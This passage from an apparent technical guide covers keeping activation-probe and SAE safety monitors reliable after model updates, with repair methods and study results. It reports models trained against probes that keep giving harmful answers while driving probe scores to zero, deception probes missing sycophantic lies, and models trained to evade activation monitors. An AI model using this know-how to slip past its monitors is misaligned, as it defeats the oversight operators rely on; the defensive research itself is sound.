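If a feature's direction is long in one model and has almost no length in the other, the feature seems to exist only in the first. The abstract of *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports crosscoder results in which fine-tuning repurposed features the base model already had. Galichin and colleagues cite other work in which crosscoders found features specific to the fine-tuned model, such as those for using tools, so it is still unclear from crosscoder results how often new features appear.

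The main drawback of using a crosscoder for monitoring is that it is a new dictionary, so the operator still has to find the old SAE's features in it and would need to train another crosscoder after the next update. A crosscoder may also depend on its random seed, as ordinary SAEs do. If its training penalises long directions, it can shrink a weak but real direction to almost nothing, which would make a shared feature look new.

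### When to keep, relabel or replace a dictionary

No study sets tested limits for this decision, but the measurements point to different responses:

| Result on stored text | Response |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error close to the old model's; the monitor's features still follow their old strengths; labels score as well as before | Keep the dictionary and labels. |
| Reconstruction error close to the old model's; some features fire on different text, or their labels score worse | Keep the dictionary, write new labels for those features, and reconsider whether the monitor should use them. |
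| Reconstruction error clearly higher, especially on harmful prompts or hard negatives | Stop relying on the labels, and train a new dictionary if the monitor still needs one. |

Relabelling takes little work if the operator limits it to the features in use, but replacing the dictionary takes more. Gerasimov and colleagues offer one way to make the new dictionary more stable. They pooled features from several training runs and initialised a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, although some features became less stable during that training. Once the new dictionary is trained, the operator has to match or reselect the monitor's features, label them, set a new threshold and start new baselines, ideally while both dictionaries run in parallel.

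If the monitor uses only a few features, the operator may not need a dictionary. A feature's encoder weights usually work like a linear probe, so the operator can save them and run them on the new model as a frozen probe, with the same checks as any other frozen probe. This keeps the old scores comparable with the new ones, unless the SAE allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each token.

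## Repairing a monitor that has drifted

When checks show that a monitor's error rates have moved, the operator can choose from five repairs, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Repair | What it needs | Labels | What it restores | What it leaves broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | stored benign prompts, scored on the new model | no new ones | the FPR | ranking that has become worse |
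| Restandardise the activations | the probe's training prompts, run through the new model | no new ones, but both classes in their original proportions | roughly, the old scale of the scores | a signal that has moved to another direction |
| Realign the activations | any relevant prompts, run through both models | none | the ranking | often the FPR |
| Refit the probe | labelled prompts, run through the new model | old ones if they still apply, otherwise new ones | the ranking, if the layer still carries the information | the old threshold, which no longer applies |
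| Redesign the monitor | everything a launch needs | yes | depends on the new design | errors in the labels |

### Re-setting the threshold

The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model and sets a new threshold by the same rule as at launch. For a target FPR of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 new scores. The probe, layer and pooling rule stay the same. The operator needs the text of the prompts because scores from the old model can't be used to set a threshold for the new one.

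Shire and Kim tested this on the nine cases of their first phase, which used open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The updates had multiplied the false-positive rate by 1.6 to 17. Re-setting the threshold brought the mean rate to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with the stored prompts and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh ones. It also worked with a small neural network in place of the linear probe. These results are averages over many random splits of the prompts. An operator re-sets the threshold only once, so that threshold has the same sampling error as one set at launch.

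A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old recall. After the update from Mistral-7B base to Instruct, with the threshold reset to give the old FPR, the monitor caught 63% of attacks in the WildGuardMix prompts, down from 71% before the update, and 35% in the Aegis 2.0 prompts, down from 40%. AUROC had hardly changed. In the other seven cases, recall ended close to or above its old level. The FPR had risen in all nine cases before the reset, so these results don't show how much recall a new threshold would recover after an update that makes a probe flag too little.

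Some operators can't keep benign prompts, perhaps for privacy reasons, and have only unlabelled traffic. They can use quantile transfer, which sets the new threshold so that the same share of requests reaches it. If 14 of 1,000 requests reached the threshold on the old model, the new threshold is the fourteenth-highest of 1,000 scores on the new model. In the same nine cases, this method gave 0.98 to 1.09 times the target rate, provided that 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the model changed.

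A third method moves the threshold with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores:

new threshold = μ_new + (old threshold − μ_old) × σ_new / σ_old

This works only if the distribution keeps its shape. Shire and Kim also tried it on a detector that scores a prompt by its similarity to stored ones. On Qwen2.5, recall fell to almost zero at most layers, and on Mistral the false positive rate was 3 to 55 times its target. Sorting the scores is just as easy and requires no assumption about their distribution.

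### When a new threshold misleads

**The benign prompts come from another population.** Shire and Kim took their prompts from the population the threshold was meant for. They cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *The Base Case*, which re-set thresholds on two other open models and restored the FPR only when the benign inputs came from the right population. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set for a 5% FPR on curated instructions flagged 12% to 20% of real users' benign messages. Even with the right population, re-setting the threshold corrects only the average FPR. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the FPR much more on safe prompts that sound dangerous than on ordinary ones, so a re-set based on ordinary prompts would probably leave most of that rise uncorrected.

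**The share of harmful prompts has changed.** This affects quantile transfer, which keeps the fraction of flagged requests fixed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old requests were harmful, and the monitor flagged four of them along with ten benign ones. If 50 of 1,000 new requests are harmful, a correct threshold would flag about 20 harmful and ten benign requests. Quantile transfer still allows only 14 flags, so it sets the threshold too high. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target. Recall on the Aegis prompts was 21% to 23%, or about 11 of the 50 harmful requests. With a harmful share of 25%, recall was at most 5%. The operator can avoid this problem by saving one sample of traffic and scoring it on both models.

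**The signal has weakened.** Resetting the threshold can give any monitor a false positive rate of 1%, even one that produces random scores, which would then catch 1% of attacks. To judge the repair, the operator therefore also has to measure recall at the new threshold.

The stored prompts also determine where the threshold goes, so the operator must protect them from tampering.

### Re-estimating the mean and spread

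Many probes standardise each coordinate of the activation before applying their weights:

score = w · (x − m) / s + b

Here m and s hold each coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the probe's training prompts. Restandardisation recalculates m and s on the new model and keeps w, b and the threshold. If the operator updates only m, every score changes by the same amount, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Updating s as well can change the order of the scores, because it rescales each coordinate separately.

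The result depends heavily on which prompts the operator uses. Suppose a probe has one coordinate, with w = 1 and b = 0. In training, activations had a mean of 10 on benign prompts and 14 on harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. With equal numbers of both, the overall mean m is 12 and the overall standard deviation s is 2.5. Benign scores then have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so a threshold of 0.6 gives an FPR of 1%. Now suppose an update adds 1 to every activation.

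| Prompts used for the new m and s | New m | New s | FPR at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (no repair) | 12 | 2.5 | 4.8% |
| half benign, half harmful | 13 | 2.5 | 1.0% |
| benign only | 11 | 1.5 | 27% |

The old m lay halfway between the two classes. If the new m is computed from benign prompts alone, it lies at the centre of the benign class, which moves benign scores up towards the threshold. Computing it from live traffic causes nearly the same error, because live traffic is mostly benign.

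Shire and Kim found the same pattern. After repair with the balanced training prompts, the false positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target across the nine cases. After repair with traffic that was 1% harmful, it was 5 to 10 times its target on Aegis prompts and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix. Repair with this traffic was worse than no repair in eight of the nine cases.

Restandardisation is less accurate than a new threshold and easier to get wrong, but it returns the scores to roughly their old scale. This matters if another component uses the scores. For example, Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines the probe's score with a classifier's, and a new threshold for the probe would leave the combined score shifted.

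### Realigning activations

If an update has moved the signal to a different direction, the operator can try to move it back. Realignment uses the same unlabelled prompts on both models and finds a matrix A and an offset c that turn each new activation into something close to the old one:

A × new activation + c ≈ old activation

The operator then applies the old probe to the result. In the toy successor model, where the first and third coordinates had switched places, A would swap them back. The activation (0, 1, 3) would become (3, 1, 0) again, and its score would return from −2 to 4. The same map works for every probe at that layer, which helps an operator with many monitors.

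There are two common ways to fit A. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in A. The orthogonal Procrustes method restricts A to rotations and reflections, so A can't stretch or shrink vectors.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of monitor, update and other settings, using Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe needed repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired it in all 111. Updates affected the personal-data monitor most, lowering its AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15. Realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. AUROC became worse when Duan paired the activations wrongly or used a random rotation, so the repair depended on matching the prompts. Duan does not specify how the map was fitted.

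Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. That rule is lenient, though most recoveries were nearly complete. He also reports that no probe needed score calibration, a later step in his sequence of repairs. But calibration that only shifts or stretches scores can't change AUROC, so his AUROC rule could not have shown a need for it.

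### Why two tests of realignment seem to disagree

Shire and Kim got a much less favourable result. They fitted maps on the stored benign prompts, kept the old threshold and measured the FPR in three settings, which were two phases of public model updates and their own LoRA fine-tunes. Each setting had nine units (a pair of models or a fine-tune, on one dataset). With the ridge map, the FPR was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine units in every setting. With the Procrustes map, this happened in six, four and three of the nine units, respectively.

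The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Duan checked whether realignment restored the ranking of probes whose ranking had worsened. Shire and Kim checked the threshold instead. None of their probes was stale by Duan's limits, so there was little lost ranking to restore. A worked example shows how a repair can restore the ranking but leave the threshold wrong.

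Suppose benign scores on the old model follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have mean 3 and the same spread. The threshold is 2.33. An update then moves the benign mean to 0.5 and the harmful mean to 1.7. Realignment restores the order of the scores but leaves them all 20% smaller than on the old model, so the means are 0 and 2.4 and the standard deviations are 0.8.

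| State of the monitor | AUROC | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |
| After the update, no repair | 0.80 | 3.4% | 26% |
| Threshold re-set to 2.83 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 13% |
| Realigned, old threshold | 0.98 | 0.18% | 53% |
| Realigned, threshold re-set to 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |

Realignment alone fully restores AUROC, but the FPR is then less than a fifth of its target and the monitor misses nearly half of the attacks. Resetting the threshold alone brings the FPR exactly to its target but halves the recall. Doing both returns the monitor to its original state.

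Shrinkage is a plausible reason for the ridge map's poor results. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, but 1,000 prompts can vary in at most 999 independent directions. A ridge map discards whatever a new prompt's activation contains outside those directions, which pulls the prompt's score towards the average, while a rotation discards nothing. However, Shire and Kim's prediction of how much each map would shrink the scores failed, so the explanation remains unproven. They also didn't plan the comparison between the maps in advance, and in some related tests its outcome depended on the probe's settings.

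There is better evidence that the error remaining after the Procrustes map is mostly a change in the mean and spread of the benign scores. In all 81 cases (27 in each setting), the new mean and standard deviation of those scores predicted the realigned FPR to within a factor of 1.5. A new threshold can correct that kind of error. Neither paper reports testing realignment followed by a new threshold, so the last row of the table is only a calculation.

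An operator who combines them should fit the map on one set of prompts and set the threshold on another. A flexible map reproduces old activations more accurately for the prompts it was fitted on than for new ones, so a threshold based on the fitting prompts' scores would be wrong for new prompts. Realignment can also make ranking worse. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous submission, *Fighting the Drift*, in which realigned probes sometimes did worse than frozen ones on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. The operator should therefore compare the two probes on labelled prompts before using the realigned one.

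### Refitting the probe

To refit a probe, the operator runs labelled prompts through the new model and repeats the original fitting procedure. If the monitor reads users' prompts, the operator can reuse the old training set and its labels, because a prompt that was harmful last month is still harmful. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, and running that many through a model takes little compute.

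New labels are necessary in three situations:

- The monitor reads the model's answers, and the new model writes different ones.
- The definition of a violation has changed.
- The traffic now includes benign or harmful requests unlike those in the training set.

Refitting a probe can take almost as little work as realignment if the operator kept the training data. Realignment makes more sense if somebody else trained the probe, privacy rules forced the operator to delete the data, or many probes read the same layer.

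Refitting gives the best ranking that this kind of probe can get from the new activations. In Duan's tests, it recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. If the ranking never got worse, refitting has less to recover, as in Shire and Kim's tests, where it changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002.

Refitting a probe changes its score scale, so the old threshold no longer applies. The operator has to set a new one using separate benign prompts. If the refitted probe is still too weak, the operator can try another layer or pooling rule before replacing the whole design.

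### Relative representations

An operator who expects frequent updates may prefer a monitor that depends less on one model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos tested such a design in October 2026. They chose a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, and described each activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

angle to anchor a = arccos( x · a / (‖x‖ × ‖a‖) )

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, one per anchor, regardless of the model's size. A probe trained on these lists can work on another model once that model has processed the same anchors.

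Suppose the toy model has a harmful anchor with activation (1, 0, 0) and a benign anchor with activation (0, 1, 0). A request with activation (3, 1, 0) is 18° from the harmful anchor and 72° from the benign one. A simple probe could use the difference between these angles, about 53°, as its score. In the successor model, with the first and third coordinates swapped, the request's activation becomes (0, 1, 3), the harmful anchor's becomes (0, 0, 1), and the benign anchor's stays the same. Both angles are unchanged, so this probe gives the same score, while the ordinary probe's score changes.

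An update that adds (0, 0, 4) to all activations does change the angles. The request becomes (3, 1, 4) and the anchors become (1, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 4). The request's angles to the anchors are now 25° and 36°, so the score shrinks from 53° to 11°. The ordinary probe doesn't use the third coordinate and still gives 4. Relative representations therefore protect against rotated or rearranged coordinates but can be more sensitive than an ordinary probe to a shift that all activations share.

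Bakker and Louizos also applied frozen anchored probes to the Qwen2.5 models they had fine-tuned on refusals, on which their ordinary probes had become less accurate. The table shows the range of mean AUROC losses over four fine-tunes of each model. The single-layer figures are averages over six layers.

| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers joined |
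|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The anchored probe that joined six layers into one vector was much more stable than ordinary probes. But single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model, so some of the benefit may come from using several layers. The tests did not include an ordinary six-layer probe to check this. The formula also mattered. On the 3B model, using the cosine instead of the angle raised the six-layer anchored probe's loss to between 0.063 and 0.077.

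After a fine-tune, the operator can keep the anchors' old activations or recompute them on the new model. Recomputing often helped the single-layer probes but sometimes hurt the six-layer probe, whose loss on the 3B model rose from 0.036 to 0.065 in one case. When the probe moves to an entirely different model, the operator has to recompute the activations, because the old ones may not have the right length.

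Bakker and Louizos also moved probes between models without retraining them. The probes combined information from all the model's layers to predict whether Llama-Guard-3-8B would label the model's answer unsafe. To choose the source model for transferred probes, they used labelled data from the other models but none from the target. The first three rows are averages over six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

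| Probe and model it was applied to | AUROC, BeaverTails prompts | AUROC, Toxic-chat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe trained on the same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Anchored probe trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchored probe from another of the six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Anchored probe applied to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Anchored probe applied to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
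| Anchored probe applied to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length, so the anchors clearly helped. But the results for the last two models are poor. The BeaverTails figures for the three newer models are also very uncertain, because each test set had 200 prompts and only about two to ten of the answers (1% to 5%) were unsafe.

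A transfer can fail even when the new model contains the information the probe needs. Probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. An operator can't discover such a failure without labelled examples from the new model, so this design reduces retraining but not testing. The study doesn't report the FPR at a frozen threshold. Recall at a 10% FPR fell more than AUROC did, so the threshold would still need to be checked after every transfer.

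The design also takes more compute. Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers, so comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 79 million multiplications, 600 times as many as a linear probe on the same layers. That is still far less compute than running a separate language model as a classifier.

### Choosing a repair

Recall after a trial reset of the threshold is the most useful measurement for this choice. The operator sets a new threshold using stored benign prompts, then scores the stored attacks against it. If recall is close to its launch level, the new threshold is enough. If recall is clearly lower, the monitor has become worse at ranking attacks above benign prompts near the threshold, even if AUROC has hardly changed.

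| What the checks show | Cheapest sufficient repair |
|---|---|
| Reference scores are unchanged, live flags have risen, and reviewers find the new flags correct | None; the monitor is detecting more misuse. |
| Reference scores are unchanged, but many new flags are wrong | Set a new threshold on recent benign traffic. If recall becomes too low, refit with examples from that traffic. |
| The FPR has moved on stored prompts, and recall after a trial re-set is close to its old level | Keep the new threshold. |
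| The same, but another component uses the raw scores | Restandardise on the balanced training prompts, then re-set the threshold. |
| Recall after a trial re-set is clearly lower, and the old labelled prompts still apply | Refit the probe and set a new threshold. |
| The same, but the training data are unavailable or many probes share the layer | Realign, then re-set the threshold on separate prompts. |
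| The definition of a violation has changed | Relabel the affected examples, refit and set a new threshold. |
| A refitted probe is still too weak | Try another layer or pooling rule, then another kind of monitor. |

A monitor that reads SAE features follows the same order, with a new dictionary among the most expensive options.

### The test before returning to service

The operator should test the repaired monitor on the production system with prompts that were not used in the repair. Until it passes, the operator can keep the old model in service or send the affected traffic to a text classifier.

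1. **Measure the FPR on fresh benign traffic.** With a 1% target, 5,000 prompts for setting the threshold and another 5,000 for the test, the operator should expect about 50 flags. Both samples have sampling error, so anything from 30 to 70 is consistent with a correct repair. With 1,000 prompts in each, the range would be roughly 1 to 19, which is too wide to be of much use.

2. **Repeat the count for smaller groups**, including each major language and benign prompts that sound dangerous. The operator should decide the limits for these groups before seeing the results.

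3. **Measure recall at the new threshold for each kind of harm.** Shire and Kim deliberately built some updates that weakened detection of a single category. In three of them, neither AUROC nor the estimated FPR gave any warning. Held-out sets of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed all three, though Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the results.

4. **Run the repaired monitor on live traffic without acting on its flags.** Reviewers read a sample of those flags, and a random audit covers some of the requests it clears. The scores from this trial also supply the new baselines for drift.

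If the monitor fails, the operator moves to the next repair and tests it on another unused set of prompts.

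## Testing whether the signal still tracks behaviour

The checks so far compare a monitor's scores with its earlier scores or with labels. They don't show whether the labels describe what the operator cares about. Suppose a probe flags 360 of 400 harmful test prompts, and the model refuses 380 of the 400. After an update, every score is the same, but the model refuses only 200. The probe's recall is still 90% and the drift charts show no change, even though the model now helps with 200 harmful requests instead of 20.

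The probe still flags harmful requests accurately, so an operator can use it to block them, but its stable scores are not evidence that the model is still safe.

### Harm probes on models that stop refusing

*Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim cite, found this gap in compressed models. A frozen probe for harmful prompts could keep its AUROC, but this did not show that the model still refused those prompts. After pruning that set two of every four weights to zero, the probe also flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold.

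Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied frozen probes to models after a small fine-tune had damaged their safety training. Across four layers and three fine-tuning runs, the probes ranked harmful prompts above benign ones with an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.942. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.813, so the weakest probe was barely better than the wording alone.

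Probes fitted to the model's own refusals can behave differently. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) describes such probes for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The researchers labelled each prompt by whether the model refused it, then used another network to compress the prompts into fewer vectors. The models refused fewer harmful prompts after compression, and in most layers the probes' scores for these prompts fell to the level of scores for prompts that the models answer.

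The choice of labels doesn't always determine what a probe detects. A well-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most benign ones, so harm labels and refusal labels are nearly the same on ordinary data.

### Detecting harm or detecting a coming refusal

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, separated the two by using prompts on which models disagree. They tested 38 monitors on 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. Half of the monitors read the last token of the user's request, and the other half read the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

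For two models, A and B, the team took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They calculated how well A's scores predicted A's refusals, as an AUROC, and did the same for B. They then added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. Here is an example with four prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Same score in both models | Score that follows A's refusals | Score that follows B's refusals |
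|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | answers | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | refuses | answers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | answers | refuses | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | answers | refuses | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If both models give the same scores, the AUROC is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the result is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If each model's scores follow its own refusals, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For comparison, a model's own probability of beginning its answer with a refusal gave 0.45 to 0.49.

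One of the monitors, Latent Guard, compares an activation with the average harmful and average harmless activation at every layer. It scored 0.04 at the end of the request, so it was almost independent of each model's decision there. It scored 0.23 at the end of the template.

The team then tested how many harmful prompts each monitor caught, using 2,248 requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged the same share of benign prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%.

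| Signal | Harmful prompts caught (median over models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, end of template | 44% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples as the linear probe | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |

Within a model, Latent Guard at the end of the template beat refusals by a median of 7.4 points, less than the apparent 12-point gap. Much of that gain may come from the way the team counted refusals, by searching for standard phrases. In an audit of 135 harmful prompts that this method counted as answered, only 13 answers gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

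Across all 38 monitors, those that clearly beat the model's refusals also followed its decisions closely, except when false alarms were counted only on harmless requests with alarming words. In that case, probes trained on 500 or more examples per class did much better than refusals, even though they were mostly independent of them. But at the thresholds this required, the probes trained on the most examples flagged at least 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

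This is a problem for anyone who wants a monitor to catch what the model misses. If a persuasive prompt makes the model willing to help, a monitor that detects when the model is about to refuse will also give the prompt a low score. A monitor at the end of the request is more independent, but here it caught no more than a text classifier. The disagreement test also can't detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share, so a test score near zero doesn't prove that a monitor detects harm rather than refusal.

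### Deception probes

Labels for deception have to describe the model's conduct, because the same false sentence can be a lie or a mistake. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes test sets that distinguish the two by comparing several of a model's answers. In one set, researchers fine-tuned models to know a user's gender and keep it secret. They counted an answer as a lie if the model denied knowing the gender but parallel tests showed that it knew.

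Deception probes can score almost perfectly on familiar data and still miss some deceptive responses. According to Shire and Kim, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported an AUROC above 0.998 on one model. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on control responses, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset. These figures are compatible, because if the missed 4% still scored above 95% of the controls on average, they would lower the AUROC by only 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.002.

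A perfect score may also come from an easy test. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about another. But the test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and only 12 facts per subject, and the researchers warn that the probes may have learned to recognise the template used to produce the lies.

Other kinds of lie are harder to detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data. Those probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, and what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which means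 it usually ranked true and false statements the wrong way round.

The same study suggests that an update can cause such a failure. Probes transferred between sycophantic lies and the other types much better in base models than in chat models. Post-training had apparently made the direction for sycophantic lies more distinct from the others. A general lie probe trained on a base model could therefore miss sycophantic lies in the chat version, with no change in its results on a test set of ordinary lies.

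Better training data can fix some of these failures. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes for Gemma 3 models broke down when the style of the text changed. Adding more styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for the 4B and 27B models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published probes on a model playing characters with false beliefs, and notes that some probes presented as deception detectors are often trained in a way that makes them lie detectors in effect. Kumar's result covers new styles, not new reasons for lying, so an operator should leave whole kinds of deception out of the training data and test on them.

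### Using one probe for training and monitoring

Some developers want to train models against probes, so that the model learns to avoid whatever the probe detects. The model may instead learn to get a low score without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this in September 2026 on Mistral 7B Instruct, a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed, and Qwen3-14B.

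For each token of the model's answers, the training added a penalty of

max(0, 1 + score)

A token scoring 4 received a penalty of 5, and one scoring −1 or lower received none. Another penalty kept the model's answers to benign prompts close to the original ones.

With a frozen probe, the penalty for harmful answers fell to zero, but the models kept giving them. Scores on StrongREJECT, which measures harmful compliance, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. In the Llama model, the activations of harmful answers moved to the safe side of the threshold within the first five training steps, so the probe flagged none of them. Benign activations moved in the same direction, so the two groups stayed apart. Ordinary updates cause the same kind of shift, but here the training produced it directly.

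The team also tried updating the probe after every training step. This reduced harmful answers, but the models rarely learned to refuse. They often treated harmful requests as harmless or produced broken text. Updating the probe also raised Qwen's honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. During training on harmfulness, the linear probes turned by up to about 90°. At 90°, the final direction is unrelated to the original, so an operator still using the first probe would be measuring something else.

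After this training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. The probes for harmfulness had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. Those for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The researchers conclude that training against probes does not necessarily make a model impossible to monitor.

The main test used answers from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained model still represents harmful and harmless text differently, but not that a new probe would detect the model's own misconduct. In one example, the model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, and the new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". On MASK, new dishonesty probes had an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.72, although the AUROC for the original model was also low, at 0.73.

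An operator should not use the same probe for training and monitoring. Training against a probe lowers its score whether or not the model improves, so a low score afterwards is weak evidence about behaviour. Keeping the monitor and its test data out of training, then refitting it on the finished model and comparing its flags with what the model does, is safer. A second frozen probe kept out of training may not be enough, because if it points in a similar direction to the first, training against the first will lower its scores too.

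Refitting doesn't always recover the whole signal, even when no probe is used in training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to track information stated in the prompt while a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, far less than the 98% that Duan found after fine-tuning and quantisation.

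Researchers have also trained models to evade activation monitors, so the tests in this section are weaker evidence when a model or the people training it may be trying to avoid detection.

### Internal readings and behavioural tests

Some monitors track a model's general tendencies, such as sycophancy or power-seeking. Persona vectors (Chen and colleagues, 2025) are directions in a model's activations that separate answers showing a trait from answers that don't. A developer can measure how far the activations move along these directions during fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues (2026) built a similar method, trait-space monitoring, from four kinds of fine-tuning data. Kaplan reports that it separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three new kinds of data.

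The alternative is to ask the model questions and grade the answers. Kaplan's October 2026 study used both methods on the same models. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, and added 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. To measure random variation, he compared two sets of answers from one unchanged model and found no difference, as expected.

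| Comparison | Internal readings | Answers | Which changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues, during fine-tuning | significant drift | measurable misalignment at about the same point | neither |
| Llama 3.1 8B, as the harmful share rose | moved steadily | moved with the readings | neither |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on | moved steadily | no detectable change up to a 75% harmful share; clear change at 90% | internal readings |
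| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off | moved steadily | moved steadily | neither |

So internal readings gave an earlier signal in only one of these comparisons, when Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering. Even a few hundred tokens of reasoning kept most of the change from appearing in its answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text had roughly half that effect, though Kaplan is less certain of this estimate.

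"First" here means at a lower share of harmful data. Kaplan compared separately trained models, so the result doesn't show how many days of warning an operator would get. A small early rise could also be random variation between training runs.

Qwen's internal readings were either an early warning or a false alarm, depending on how people use the model. With reasoning always on, its answers were no worse until most of the training data was harmful. But operators often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save money, and the change in behaviour would then appear. Kaplan recommends running behavioural tests with reasoning both on and off. Operators should also check each trait separately, because an average over all the questions would have missed the change.

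### Causal tests

An operator can test whether a direction affects behaviour by changing the model's activations along it. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the two standard changes are

steering: x → x + αu
ablation: x → x − (x · u)u

Steering adds the direction to the activation in an amount set by α, and ablation removes the activation's existing component along that direction. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is x = (3, 1, 0), then x · u = 2.6, so ablation subtracts 2.6u and leaves (1.44, −1.08, 0), which has no component along u.

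A refusal direction is sufficient to cause refusals if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and necessary if removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied both tests to models compressed by 50%. The refusal directions found in the compressed models passed both tests with every compression method tested.

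A direction can be a good detector and still fail the ablation test. The LessWrong forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* compares directions found by taking the difference between the two class averages with directions found by logistic regression.

| Model and behaviour | Did ablating the class-average direction suppress the behaviour? | Did ablating the logistic-regression direction? |
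|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | yes | yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | no, a 3-point change the wrong way | yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | yes | no effect |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, refusal | no | not at three of four checkpoints |

According to the post, every direction could detect its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 and steer it, but the post's table lists an AUROC of 0.49 for the class-average direction on Mistral. Even without Mistral, two of the six directions failed the ablation test.

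A monitor can be useful even if it fails this test, since a direction can reliably indicate a behaviour without causing it. But failure means the direction can stop tracking the behaviour, so the operator should compare the two more often. Passing doesn't show how often the monitor is wrong. The operator should also ablate a random direction and check the model's performance on unrelated tasks, because general damage to the model can change how often it refuses.

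### Paired inputs

Another test compares inputs that differ only in the target property. This is especially useful for a monitor that is supposed to apply a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. In the example below, neither the rule nor the case is enough to determine the answer:

| | Data kept for 30 days | Data kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | allowed | violation |
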